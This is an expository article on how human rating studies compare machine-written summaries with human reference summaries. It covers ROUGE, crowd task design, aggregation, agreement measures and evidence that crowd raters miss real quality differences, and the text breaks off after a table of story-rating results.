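# Human evaluation of machine-written summaries against human reference summaries

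## Summaries, references and the question of human performance

Automatic summarization is the use of a computer program to shorten a text while keeping its most important information. Since 2019, several research groups have reported that their models write summaries as good as human-written ones. The evidence is usually a rating study, in which people read a document and score a machine-written and a human-written summary of it, typically from 1 to 5. The researchers then compare the two sets of scores with a statistical test. How much such a study proves depends on what the raters saw, how many documents they scored, which test the researchers chose and who wrote the human summaries. Abstracts rarely include these details.

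Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2024), in *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization*, trace the field back to the 1950s. They define the task as distilling the most important information from a source into an abridged version "for a particular user (or users) and task (or tasks)". Which summary is best therefore depends on who will read it and why. A commuter and an insurer want different sentences from the same report of a flood, so no summary is best for both. A rater who isn't told who the intended reader is has to imagine one.

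### Copying sentences and writing new ones

An extractive program labels each sentence of a document 1 (keep) or 0 (drop) and copies the few it keeps into a summary. An abstractive program writes new text, one word at a time. It is trained on many documents paired with human summaries, and training adjusts its parameters until the words of the human summary become probable given the document. Hybrid systems extract key passages first and then write from them.

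Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a news article about Nik Wallenda, a high-wire performer who planned to walk on top of a moving 400-foot observation wheel in Orlando. The extractive summary copies three sentences from the article. It opens with "Tough challenge:", apparently the start of a photo caption, and never gives Wallenda's first name. The abstractive summary names Wallenda and the wheel immediately, then lists his earlier walks (the Grand Canyon, Niagara Falls, the Chicago skyscrapers) in one sentence, where the article uses two. Copied sentences are as accurate as the source, but together they can be repetitive or disjointed. New wording reads better but risks hallucination, which in summarization means a statement that the source does not support.

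The human summary of the same article is odd. It begins by saying that "the 36-year-old" will stage a stunt on April 29, and it never mentions the wheel. It also gives 1978 as the year Wallenda's great-grandfather died, a date that does not appear in the article as the survey prints it. Many readers would prefer the abstractive summary.

A reference summary is the human-written summary that a dataset supplies for a document. Researchers train models on the references in one part of a dataset and use those in another part, which the models have not trained on, as an answer key. In the datasets that matter most here, journalists and Reddit users wrote the references for their own readers.

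PEGASUS is an abstractive summarization model that Google researchers introduced in 2019. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) trained it in two stages. They first removed whole sentences from a huge collection of web pages or news articles and had the model write the missing sentences from the remaining text. They chose sentences that shared many words with the rest of the document, on the theory that such sentences resemble a summary. This stage needs no human summaries, so training material is almost unlimited. In the second stage, fine-tuning, they trained the model further on documents with reference summaries, separately for each of 12 datasets.

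*PEGASUS*, a post on Google's research blog by Liu and Zhao (2020), who also co-wrote the paper of the same name, gives an example of the model doing more than copying. A BBC article named four decommissioned frigates without using the word "four", and the model's summary had "four Royal Navy frigates". Liu and Zhao then edited the article to add and remove ships. The model counted correctly from two to five but wrote "seven" when there were six. Its five-ship summary also shows that a new sentence can be wrong in a part nobody is checking. The number is right, but the summary says no bids had come in for the ships, while the article says only that nobody had proposed to preserve them and refers to "the bids received".

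### What ROUGE measures

The standard automatic way to check a summary against its reference is ROUGE, a family of scores that Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. ROUGE-1 counts the words that the two texts share, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, even with gaps. In its common form, ROUGE-1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts, on a scale from 0 to 100. A perfect copy of the reference scores 100, so no model can score higher than the reference. A summary that improves on the reference, say by mentioning the observation wheel, loses points for being different. A score of 45 shows how closely a summary resembles the reference, and does not mean 45 percent of human quality. Two good writers who summarize the same article separately will not score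 100 against each other. Newer metrics such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of the words instead of exact matches, but they have the same ceiling when they measure closeness to a reference.

A bad summary can also resemble its reference more closely than a good summary resembles its own. One article in the PEGASUS paper reports a burglary at a pet shop. According to the reference, the thieves took an African Grey parrot from a shop in Caerphilly. In the model's summary, they took a Yorkshire terrier worth 100,000 pounds from a shop in Stoke-on-Trent. The terrier, the price and the town appear nowhere in the article, but both sentences contain the words "has been stolen from a pet shop in". The two sentences therefore share 8 words, out of 16 in the reference and 17 in the summary (counting "100,000" and "Stoke-on-Trent" as split at the punctuation). The ROUGE-1 score is 2 ×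 8 ÷ 33, or 48 on a 100-point scale, as Zhang and colleagues report. The same calculation on word pairs gives a ROUGE-2 of about 45. Their example of a good summary, about Chelsea football club's summer fixtures, has a ROUGE-2 of 16. It lists the right four matches, but it refers to Chelsea as "jose mourinho's side" and "the blues", and the reference does not.

The PEGASUS researchers write that ROUGE has "no sense of linguistic quality", and Liu and Zhao add that automatic metrics give no comparison with human performance. To make that comparison, the researchers asked people to evaluate the summaries.

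### Asking people

Human evaluators usually give a summary a Likert rating, which is a score on a short ordered scale. Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT*, call this the most common method of human evaluation and give the usual range as 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Strictly, a Likert scale adds up the answers to several such questions, and a single score is a Likert-type item, but papers on summarization seldom make this distinction.

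A rater can give one score for the whole summary or a separate score for each quality dimension, meaning one aspect of quality. The instructions that Gao and colleagues reproduce define four:

- Relevance is whether the summary contains all the important points of the article and only those.
- Consistency is whether its facts agree with the article's. Many researchers call this faithfulness.
- Fluency is the quality of the individual sentences.
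- Coherence is how well the sentences fit together as a whole.

Other studies have raters score informativeness, roughly how much of the important content a summary includes. Using several scores lets raters judge the facts and the prose separately. Gao and colleagues print a mangled summary of a football report that three experts all scored 1 for consistency, but 4, 2 and 3 for fluency. For an overall rating, each expert would have had to combine both judgments into one number, with no guidance in the 1 to 5 scale on how to weigh them.

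The same problem affects the comparison with human writers. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, had crowd raters score reference summaries and the output of five language models from early 2026. The references led on informativeness and faithfulness by 0.17 to 0.51 points, but trailed two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on coherence by 0.13 to 0.25 points. The researchers suspect that earlier studies found that models matched or beat people partly because overall judgments mixed fluency with content. That is plausible, but it can hardly be the whole explanation, since their own raters also ranked the summaries overall and placed the human ones above each of the five models more often than not. Raters who score content separately may, however, rank differently from those who don't. Seven years after PEGASUS, researchers still dispute whether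 models summarize as well as people.

Experts are expensive, so many researchers hire raters through a crowd platform, a website where anyone can pay many strangers to do small pieces of work. The PEGASUS researchers used Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005. Work there was divided into human intelligence tasks, or HITs. Amazon Web Services' *Introduction to Amazon Mechanical Turk* describes a HIT as "a single, self-contained task", such as identifying the colour of a car in a photo. In a summarization study, one HIT might be a document and the summaries to rate. According to Pew Research Center, whoever offered the work posted each HIT with directions, a reward and the qualifications workers needed, and paid Amazon a commission on top of the reward.

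Amazon shut down Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026, after competitors such as Prolific had spent years taking a growing share of the market, according to *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, an account in In These Times by the former worker Krista Pawloski. Researchers can still reanalyse surviving ratings from Mechanical Turk studies, but they can't rerun those studies on the platform.

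### One result in several wordings

The PEGASUS raters scored summaries from three datasets: XSum (BBC articles), CNN/DailyMail and Reddit TIFU (Reddit posts). The researchers describe the outcome in several ways. In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that their summaries "achieve human performance on multiple datasets". In the introduction, they call the summaries "at least as good as reference summaries for the datasets we assessed" and later claim "human-level summarization performance". In the results section, they repeat "at least as good as" for the models trained on all the available references, but more cautiously describe those trained on far fewer as "not measurably worse than human summaries" on the two news datasets. In the blog post, under the heading "Human-Quality summaries", Liu and Zhao report that raters "do not consistently prefer the human summaries".

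A reader in a hurry could take all of these for the same claim. They differ in how much they assert.

"Not measurably worse" means that a measurement failed to find a deficit. This is true of any model if the measurement is crude enough. With five documents and two raters, hardly anything would be measurably worse than a human summary. "At least as good as" is a claim about the summaries themselves, and it rules out even a deficit too small for the study to detect. "Do not consistently prefer" is vaguer than either. It could fairly describe raters who favoured the human summary for 55 documents out of 100, although the human summaries would still be ahead.

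The term "human performance" also misdescribes the other side of the comparison. The raters saw the dataset's reference for each article, not the best summary a person could write, and the Wallenda example shows that a reference can leave out the main event. A model might equal such a reference and still fall well short of a competent writer who set out to summarize the article for those raters. Raters can also judge a reference too harshly, since one that a journalist wrote to sit beside a headline may work well there but look poor on its own.

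When raters give a model's summaries and the reference summaries similar scores, it is unclear from the scores alone how strongly this supports the claim that the model writes as well as a person.

The answer depends on several decisions. Researchers choose the documents and obtain a machine summary and a human reference summary for each. They design the rating task, which determines what the raters see and which qualities they score. They recruit the raters, whose care and skill limit how small a difference the scores can reveal. A statistical test then estimates how easily chance could have produced the gap between the two sets of scores, and a decision rule turns the result into a verdict such as "human performance". The meaning of that verdict depends on the quality of the references. If they are poor, even a flawless test on thousands of documents can show only that the model matches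 or beats poor summaries.

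## How a crowd rating task for summaries is set up

In the PEGASUS rating study, each task showed a worker one document and four summaries of it. The instructions were to read the document and then rate the quality of each summary from 1 ("Poor summary") to 5 ("Great summary"). Zhang and colleagues list their settings in an appendix and print a screenshot of one task. Most of the settings guard against a specific distortion in the ratings, but few prevent it completely.

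### The PEGASUS task

The researchers sampled 100 documents from each of their three datasets but don't explain how they chose them. Random sampling would keep anyone from picking documents that suit a model. Whether 100 documents are enough depends on how small a difference the study needs to detect.

In the main experiment, one of the four summaries was the human reference. Two came from versions of PEGASUS, one trained first on web pages and the other on news articles. The fourth came from a smaller model that had skipped this stage of training. The researchers shuffled the summaries and did not mark the reference, but raters could still guess which one a person had written from clues in the text. *SummEval*, by Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, prints a CNN/DailyMail reference that ends with an invitation to click for Manchester United news. Model output can also be recognizable, for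 example by missing capitals. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Model for Extractive and Abstractive Summarization using Inconsistency Loss*, restored capitals and normal spacing before showing model summaries to raters.

The same people scored all four summaries of a document, so their strictness has little effect on the paired difference, which is the model's score minus the reference's score on that document. For example, someone who never gives more than a 3 marks down both summaries.

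Three workers did each task independently, for 1 US dollar each, so one dataset cost 300 dollars plus Amazon's commission. Using three raters limits the influence of any one person's judgment. The researchers don't report how long the task took, so it is hard to judge whether a dollar was fair pay. Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, also showed raters an article with four summaries, and put the time for five articles at about 20 minutes. At that pace, the PEGASUS workers would have earned 15 dollars an hour. But a flat fee pays the same to someone who skims the task in a minute, and it makes long documents unattractive. Hsu and colleagues wanted five raters for every article but settled for at least three, because workers always skipped the longest articles.

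The PEGASUS researchers accepted only workers in the United States who had completed at least 1,000 HITs and had an approval rate (the share of past submissions that clients accepted) of at least 95 percent. These filters exclude newcomers and people whose work clients often refuse, but not careless workers whose clients never checked their work. Requiring a US location is a rough way to select for fluent English. The exact thresholds look like convention, since Tang and colleagues required 98 percent and 500 HITs, and Fabbri and colleagues required 97 percent and 10,000 HITs.

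Zhang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with different workers who met the criteria, a step most studies don't include. They report "very similar results" but give no figures for the repeats, so readers can't tell how similar the results were.

A second experiment compared the reference with four versions of PEGASUS, each trained on a different number of human summaries. The page had room for only four of the five summaries, so the researchers left one out at random each time. This kept the cost of each task the same, but a given model could be compared directly with the reference on only about 60 of every 100 documents, those where the omitted summary came from one of the other three models.

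### Three scores for one summary

The screenshot shows a news report about the death of Zoe Tynan, a footballer who was hit by a train at a station in Merseyside. Two of the four summaries include her death and its cause. A third includes her death and her age, 18, but leaves out the train. The fourth begins with the mugging of a 27-year-old woman by two men in Liverpool, which the report doesn't mention, and then quotes the Tynan family's statement.

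For each summary, the researchers kept the median, or middle, of the three raters' scores. The scores below are invented because the paper doesn't give the real ones for this document.

| Summary | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: death and age | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.0 |
| B: death and train | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.3 |
| C: death and train, reworded | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.7 |
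| D: mugging | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |

Rater 2 gave the mugging summary a 4, probably without reading it. This score doubles the mean from 1 to 2 but doesn't change the median. The argument for using the median is that one careless rater out of three can't change it much.

Rater 3 gave summary A a 1. That may be the most careful score in the table, because the document as raters saw it never mentions Tynan's age, and a strict reader could call the age in the summary a fabrication. Taking the median discounts this score along with the one from the rater who wasn't paying attention, because outlying scores are treated the same whether or not the rater was careful.

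Suppose A is the human reference and B is the model's summary. Their median scores are equal, but the model's mean is 1.3 points higher, mostly because of Rater 3's objection. Over 100 documents, many such chance differences cancel out, but errors that only one reader in three notices do not. If the model makes more of these errors than the human writers do, the median will not show that its summaries are worse in this respect.

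The median of three whole numbers is also a coarse measure. Scores of 4, 4, 5 and 4, 5, 5 differ by one point from one rater, yet their medians differ by a full point. Scores of 3, 3, 3 and 1, 3, 5 have the same median, even though the raters agree only in the first case. An even number of raters can produce half points, as happened in *Referenceless Quality Estimation for Natural Language Generation* (2017), which took the median of three or more ratings on a 1-to-6 scale to make the ratings more consistent.

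### One score or several

Readers of the table also can't tell that Rater 3's score of 1 was about a fact. When Fabbri and colleagues collected ratings of 16 models on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, they asked for separate scores for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance instead of a single score. This lets raters record each complaint under the right heading, but it takes more work, since a page with five summaries requires 20 scores.

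The extra scores help only if raters judge each dimension separately. One summary in that study describes a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover, an incident "caught on camera camera camera". Three people who had written about summarization scored the two dimensions very differently, giving it an average of 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency. The crowd raters gave it 3.2 and 2.8. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that the crowd raters' overall impression of a summary influenced all four of their scores, in which case the four scores may contain little more information than one.

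Hiding the source keeps raters from marking down the prose for factual errors. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a contest for programs that turn structured data into sentences. The organisers collected ratings of quality and naturalness in separate tasks, and showed the data only to the people who rated quality. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) also left out the article when they asked about coherence and repetition, which spared the raters most of the reading.

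Another option is to give raters more detailed instructions. The PEGASUS page labels only the two ends of the scale, so one person's 3 may mean "acceptable" and another's "mediocre". *Learning by Semantic Similarity Makes Abstractive Summarization Better* (2020), which compares CNN/DailyMail references with the output of the BART model, describes every point on its scale from 1 to 4. For relevance, a 3 means a clear overview and accurate information, with one or two key features missing. This is much better than a bare number, but each description combines several conditions. Both a 3 and a 4 require accuracy, and a 2 is for summaries that leave out some key features. A summary that covers everything but gets one fact wrong fits none of the four descriptions.

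### Planted summaries

Rater 2's careless 4 did no harm in the example because two other people had scored the same summary. But on a fixed budget, using more raters per summary means covering fewer documents. For the same 300 dollars, the PEGASUS team could have had one person rate each of 300 documents instead of three people rate each of 100. Steen and Markert find that, on a fixed budget, one judgement per summary gives a more reliable comparison between models. Additional raters reduce only the noise that comes from raters, while additional documents also reduce the noise from which documents happen to be in the sample.

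Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *GENIE: Toward Reproducible and Standardized Human Evaluation for Text Generation*, reached the same conclusion with a different kind of text. They had three people judge each of a model's answers to 360 school science questions, and repeated this on three days. It made little difference whether they averaged the scores or took a majority vote, though averaging ratings on a five-category scale worked slightly better. Spreading the same number of judgements over three times as many answers gave noticeably steadier results.

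When only one person rates each summary, researchers can't catch careless ratings by comparing them with other people's, so they need another check. Hsu and colleagues showed raters each article with its reference summary, four model summaries and a random summary, which was the reference for a different article. Raters scored all six for informativity, conciseness and readability. The researchers discarded every evaluation that gave the random summary 3 or more for informativity, reasoning that nobody who had read the article could think it captured the important parts.

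The trap is cheap and needs no second rater, but it isn't strict. A person who clicks at random gives the planted summary a 1 or a 2 about 40 percent of the time, and so passes. Someone who reads only the first sentence of the article will usually pass too, because a summary of an unrelated story is easy to spot. Catching these people would require a subtler trap, such as a summary of the right article with one fact changed, but honest raters would sometimes fail that one.

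Khashabi and colleagues built a more elaborate version for GENIE, a system that ran standardised rating tasks on Mechanical Turk for any research group that submitted a model's output. Workers had to pass a test before they started, and GENIE kept testing them afterwards because some people in early trials had answered properly at first and arbitrarily later. To catch workers who approved everything, it replaced 5 percent of the items with references from other items, as Hsu and colleagues had done. It replaced another 5 percent with the correct references to catch workers who rejected everything. GENIE then used a statistical model to estimate each worker's accuracy from these items and excluded the ratings of those who did badly.

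The correct references would be a poor test of raters in a study of whether models match human writers, because the quality of the references is itself in question. A rater who honestly finds them poor would fail the test, and excluding that rater would bias the result towards the human summaries. GENIE was mainly meant to rank models against each other, where this bias matters less.

Some researchers exclude workers who finish too quickly. In *Learning by Semantic Similarity*, 100 workers each rated summaries for five documents and took 24 minutes on average. The researchers dropped those who finished in less than about six and a half minutes, which left 94.

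### Good and bad neighbours

A trap summary is meant to catch careless raters, but it can also affect careful ones, because they see it on the page while scoring the other summaries, as with the mugging summary in the PEGASUS screenshot. Next to a summary of the wrong event, an ordinary one may look like a 5. If this raises the model's and the reference's scores equally, the difference between them stays the same. But the scale stops at 5, so if the trap pushes both scores up against that limit, the difference shrinks and the model looks closer to the human writer than it otherwise would.

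The two PEGASUS experiments show how much a summary's score can change depending on the other summaries shown with it. On Reddit posts in the main experiment, the version of PEGASUS trained first on news averaged 3.2, level with the references. Its summaries appeared alongside those of a model that had skipped the first stage of training and averaged 1.4. The second experiment replaced that model with versions of PEGASUS trained on fewer references. The same version of PEGASUS then averaged 2.8, and the references 3.3.

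One would expect this if the bad neighbour had made the model's summaries look better against the references than they were. But on the BBC articles of XSum, the model moved the other way, from level with the references at 3.0 to 0.2 points ahead of them at 3.4, even though the bad neighbour there had averaged only 2.0. Different workers did the rating, the documents may have differed, and chance could explain a good part of either shift. A proper test would show the same summary to some raters beside a good neighbour and to others beside a bad one.

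When summaries are shown one at a time, a rater can't see the others on the page but may still remember one they have just scored. Either each rater has to reread the document for every summary, which is expensive, or different people score the model's summary and the reference, so a rater's strictness no longer cancels out when the two scores are compared.

Most researchers therefore show several summaries on the same page and try to control which ones appear together. Fabbri and colleagues had too many models to show at once, so they divided the summaries into groups of five and put the reference in every group as a common point of comparison. They also formed new groups for each rater, so a summary grouped with bad ones for one rater might be grouped with good ones for the next.

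In GENIE's template for XSum, raters see an article with two summaries, one from the model and one the reference. The summaries are labelled A and B in random order, and nothing shows which is the reference. Raters judge aspects such as redundancy, fluency and conciseness on a five-category scale, and the system converts their answers into numbers from 0 to 1 and averages them. GENIE used the same random subset of about 300 articles for every model, at a cost of about $350, and always posted the tasks on weekdays at 10 a.m. Pacific time so that one model wouldn't be rated by weekend workers and another by Monday workers. Keeping these conditions fixed let researchers compare a new model with one from the year before without paying to rate the old one again.

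### Ranking instead of rating

If raters compare neighbouring summaries anyway, researchers can simply ask for the comparison. There are a few ways to do this:

- In full ranking, the rater puts all the summaries in order.
- In pairwise choice, the rater sees two summaries and picks the better one.
- In best-worst scaling, the rater names only the best and the worst of a set.

Ranking a full set of summaries becomes tedious as the set grows, and comparing them in pairs requires many more judgments, since four summaries make six pairs but 16 make 120. Best-worst scaling requires fewer judgments. When raters name the best and worst of four summaries, they settle five of the six pairs, leaving open only the order of the middle two.

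None of these methods depends on what a rater means by a 3, which is an advantage because raters use different parts of a scale. Tang and colleagues found that the ranges of scores pairs of raters used on the same CNN/DailyMail summaries overlapped by only 67 percent on average. An individual rater's scores aren't very stable either. When the same researchers asked 43 workers to redo their ratings a week later, the average score moved by 0.92 on a five-point scale.

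A ranking doesn't show how good the summaries are or how far apart they are in quality. A rater who finds all four summaries dreadful still has to pick a best one, and a model that ranks below the reference 60 times out of 100 may be slightly or much worse each of those times. The size of that gap matters for a claim that the model matches human writers.

Forced choices are also unreliable when the summaries are equally good. Steen and Markert tested this with 100 CNN/DailyMail articles and five summaries of each, four from models and one reference. Some raters scored the summaries on a seven-point scale and others ranked them without ties. The researchers measured reliability with Krippendorff's alpha and split-half reliability. Alpha measures how far raters agree on individual summaries, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For split-half reliability,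 they divided the judgements into two halves with no raters or documents in common and correlated the systems' average scores across the halves. A value near 1 means that a repeat of the study would probably give the systems similar scores.

Ranking was more reliable than rating for coherence (alpha of 0.43 against 0.22) but less reliable for repetition (0.18 against 0.27). Most summaries contained no repetition, so most ratings were a 7, and raters who had to rank equally clean summaries did so more or less arbitrarily. Split-half reliability was above 0.9 in all four cases, so the averages were consistent even though individual judgements were noisy.

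Tang and colleagues ran a similar comparison for factual consistency. They took 100 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, with summaries by four models, including PEGASUS and BART. They divided the articles into blocks of five, gave each block to three Mechanical Turk workers, and limited each worker to two blocks. They then tried two refinements, a ten-point scale and a version of best-worst scaling in which raters also score the gap between the best and worst summaries on a three-point scale.

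| Method | CNN/DailyMail: alpha | CNN/DailyMail: split-half | XSum: alpha | XSum: split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Rating, 1 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best-worst with gap | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

On XSum, ratings from 1 to 5 and best-worst scaling are about equally reliable, but on CNN/DailyMail, ratings from 1 to 5 are barely reliable. The average ratings explain the difference. On XSum, one model (BERTSUM) averaged 2.8 while the other three averaged between 3.3 and 3.4, so two halves of the data could correlate well just because BERTSUM scored lowest in both. On CNN/DailyMail, all four models averaged between 3.9 and 4.0. Raters using the 1-to-5 scale could give every summary a 4 or a 5, and did, while best-worst scaling required them to pick the best and worst summaries.

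Five-point ratings did badly when the sets of summaries were similar in quality, which is a concern for anyone using them to compare a good model with human references. The PEGASUS ratings may still have value, because Tang and colleagues asked about factual consistency rather than overall quality, they included no human summaries, and a correlation across only four models can vary widely. Still, two writers can look equal on a five-point scale only because raters give nearly everything a 4.

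Some tasks collect both rankings and scores. In the contest for data-to-text programs, workers ranked five outputs, with ties allowed, and also scored them. In *SCURank*, Wang, Lin and Kao (2026) had three Mechanical Turk workers compare two models' summaries of 30 articles from each of two datasets. The workers scored faithfulness, conciseness and completeness from 1 to 5, then chose a winner or declared a tie. On XSum, 40 percent of the comparisons were ties. Without that option, many of the recorded wins and losses would have reflected no real preference.

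### What others need to repeat the task

Steen and Markert surveyed 58 papers from 2017 to 2019 that introduced a summarization model and had people evaluate it. The papers contain 95 rating studies, of which only 26 are fully described, including six of the 49 crowdsourced ones. The most common omission is the number of different raters, which is missing for 58 of the 95 studies. A study with 100 summaries and three judgements on each could have used three raters or 300. With only three, the result depends heavily on their individual tastes, which the usual significance tests don't account for.

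The PEGASUS appendix is well above this standard. It gives the instructions, scale, pay, filters and rule for combining scores, and the researchers published the page template. But it doesn't report the number of different workers either. The 300 completed tasks for each dataset could have come from a few dozen people or mostly from three. Steen and Markert avoided this uncertainty in their own experiments by limiting each person to one block of five documents, which gave them 60 raters for each task.

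Another group that wants to repeat a rating study needs to know:

- which documents the researchers used and how they chose them;
- the exact text of every summary as raters saw it, after any tidying;
- the instructions, the scale with its labels, and which summaries shared a page in which order;
- the platform, the filters and entry tests, the pay, and the time people took;
- how many different people took part, how many tasks each of them did, and how many judged each summary;
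- the rules for rejecting ratings, and how many ratings they removed;
- how several scores for one summary became one.

The individual scores, with a code in place of each worker's name, are more useful than any of this because a reader could use them to replace the medians with means, leave out the busiest rater, or count how often a rater who disagreed with the rest was the only one to notice an error.

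## How far crowd raters can be trusted with summaries

Scores alone don't show whether a rater who disagrees with the others was careless or noticed something they missed. Researchers can check a panel of raters by measuring how closely its members agree with each other and by comparing their scores with those of experts. These two checks can give opposite results. For example, raters who all scored summaries by length would agree almost perfectly, but their scores wouldn't show which summaries were accurate.

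### Measuring agreement

The formula for Krippendorff's alpha, the usual measure of agreement among raters, is:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For scores on a scale, the disagreement between two scores is commonly the square of their difference, so a 2-point gap counts four times as much as a 1-point gap. The observed disagreement is the average over pairs of scores for the same summary, and the expected disagreement is the average over all pairs of scores in the study. Alpha is therefore 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement.

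Suppose two raters score four summaries of mixed quality and then four good ones:

| Summary | Mixed set: rater 1 | Mixed set: rater 2 | Good set: rater 1 | Good set: rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

In each set, the raters give the same score to two summaries and differ by one point on the other two, so the observed disagreement is 0.5 for both sets. In the mixed set, the expected disagreement is 4.57, and alpha is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 4.57, or 0.89. In the good set, where every score is a 4 or a 5, the expected disagreement is only 0.57, and alpha falls to 0.13 even though the raters were equally careful with both sets.

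If a model writes about as well as people, most of the summaries in a study of human parity deserve similar scores, and alpha will be low even if the raters are careful. A few terrible summaries, such as those planted to catch careless raters, raise alpha because everyone gives them a 1. A narrow range of scores probably explains part of the very low alpha that Tang and colleagues found for five-point ratings on CNN/DailyMail.

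### A panel that agreed only with itself

For SummEval, Fabbri and colleagues had five crowd workers and three experts score the same 1,600 summaries. Agreement (alpha) was 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts. The experts then reviewed the scores they disagreed on most, this time seeing each other's first-round scores, and their alpha rose to 0.71. Some of that rise must come from corrected mistakes, but some may come from conformity.

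Before the second round, the crowd looked slightly more reliable than the experts. But when the researchers averaged each panel's scores for every summary, the correlation between the two sets of averages was close to 0, so the crowd's score for a summary was almost no help in predicting the experts' score.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, score the same summaries. Its scores correlated with the experts' averages at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the quality dimension, and with the crowd's at 0.03 to 0.07. The experts' scores predicted the crowd's no better than the model's did. Narayanan also tried five smaller versions of the model. From the smallest to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd never exceeded about 0.05.

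Each crowd worker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the workers weren't clicking at random. But which model had written the summary explained only about 1 percent of the variation in their scores, which is what chance would produce, compared with 18 to 34 percent of the variation in the experts' scores. The experts' average for coherence ranged from 2.3 for the weakest model to 4.2 for BART, while anyone who relied on the crowd panel would have concluded that all 16 models were about equally good.

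This result is strange because it's hard to think of a quality that five strangers would agree on so well but that has almost no connection with a summary's author, its length or the experts' opinion of it. Narayanan does not identify the cause, but points out that the two panels worked under different rules. A clerical error would also produce this pattern. If someone had attached the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the five workers would still agree with each other, and their scores would still vary from article to article, as they do. Narayanan verified the data's structure and recomputed alpha, but neither check would reveal such a mix-up. SummEval is therefore weaker evidence against crowd workers than its near-zero correlation suggests, and its alpha of 0.49 did not reveal the problem, whatever it was.

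### Smooth prose and quick reading

*Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky* (Gillick and Liu, 2010) found a weakness in crowd ratings by comparing them with expert scores for eight programs from a 2009 evaluation. The programs had written 100-word summaries of ten related news articles. Two Mechanical Turk workers scored each summary on the experts' 1-to-10 scale, for 7 cents per score. One program just copied the opening sentences of the most recent article until it reached 100 words. The crowd workers ranked it first for both linguistic and overall quality, while the experts ranked it first for linguistic quality but sixth overall.

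Gillick and Liu conclude that non-experts are unlikely to reproduce the experts' ranking, but when the copying program is left out, the workers' average scores put the other seven programs in the experts' order, except for one swapped pair of adjacent programs. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the workers' scores were very noisy. Differences between judges explained 44 percent of the variation in their scores, and differences between programs explained 5 percent. For the experts, the figures were 28 and 13 percent. The workers also had less information, since they saw two reference summaries instead of the ten articles.

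The one program that crowd raters badly misjudged wrote fluent sentences but chose its content poorly. Modern language models nearly always write fluent sentences, so raters who reward fluency would tend to miss the errors these models make.

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 untrained Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether a person or a machine had written each of five passages from stories, news articles or recipes. Workers were right 57.9 percent of the time when the machine text came from GPT-2, and 49.9 percent of the time, no better than chance, when it came from GPT-3, a stronger model from 2020. Of the reasons given in 150 responses, about 47 percent concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and tone, and 25 percent concerned content. Some workers took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author and others as a sign of a machine.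 Three kinds of brief training raised accuracy to 55 percent at best.

Crowd raters who cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote a summary may still be able to judge its quality, because two equally good summaries should be hard to tell apart. Their attention to form is more worrying, because a summary with no spelling mistakes can still contain false statements.

Some readers can now recognize machine text very well. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had people read 300 articles, half of them written by language models. Four people who never used these models for writing performed at about chance level but were still confident. The majority vote of five people who often used them for writing was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. A two-sentence summary offers fewer clues than an article, but a rater with this skill may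 still recognize which of two unlabelled summaries came from the machine, and any liking or dislike of machine writing could then affect the score.

### How a real difference disappears

The clearest evidence that crowd ratings can hide a difference comes from a study of fiction. For *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) collected 200 Reddit story prompts, each with a human-written story, and had GPT-2 write stories for the same prompts. GPT-2's stories often strayed from the prompt within a few sentences. Three workers scored each story from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The requirements for workers were much like those for PEGASUS, but the minimum approval rate was slightly lower, at 90 percent.

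In one version, workers saw one story at a time, and different workers scored the human and machine stories. The researchers repeated the scoring of the human stories on three days with new workers. In another version, workers saw the human and machine stories for a prompt together. Three English teachers also scored all the human stories and, a week later, all the machine stories. The table shows the average score for human stories minus the average score for machine stories.

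| Quality | Crowd, one story at a time (three days) | Crowd, both stories together | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | −0.08 to 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Coherence | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.02 to 0.27 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| Likability | −0.05 to 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

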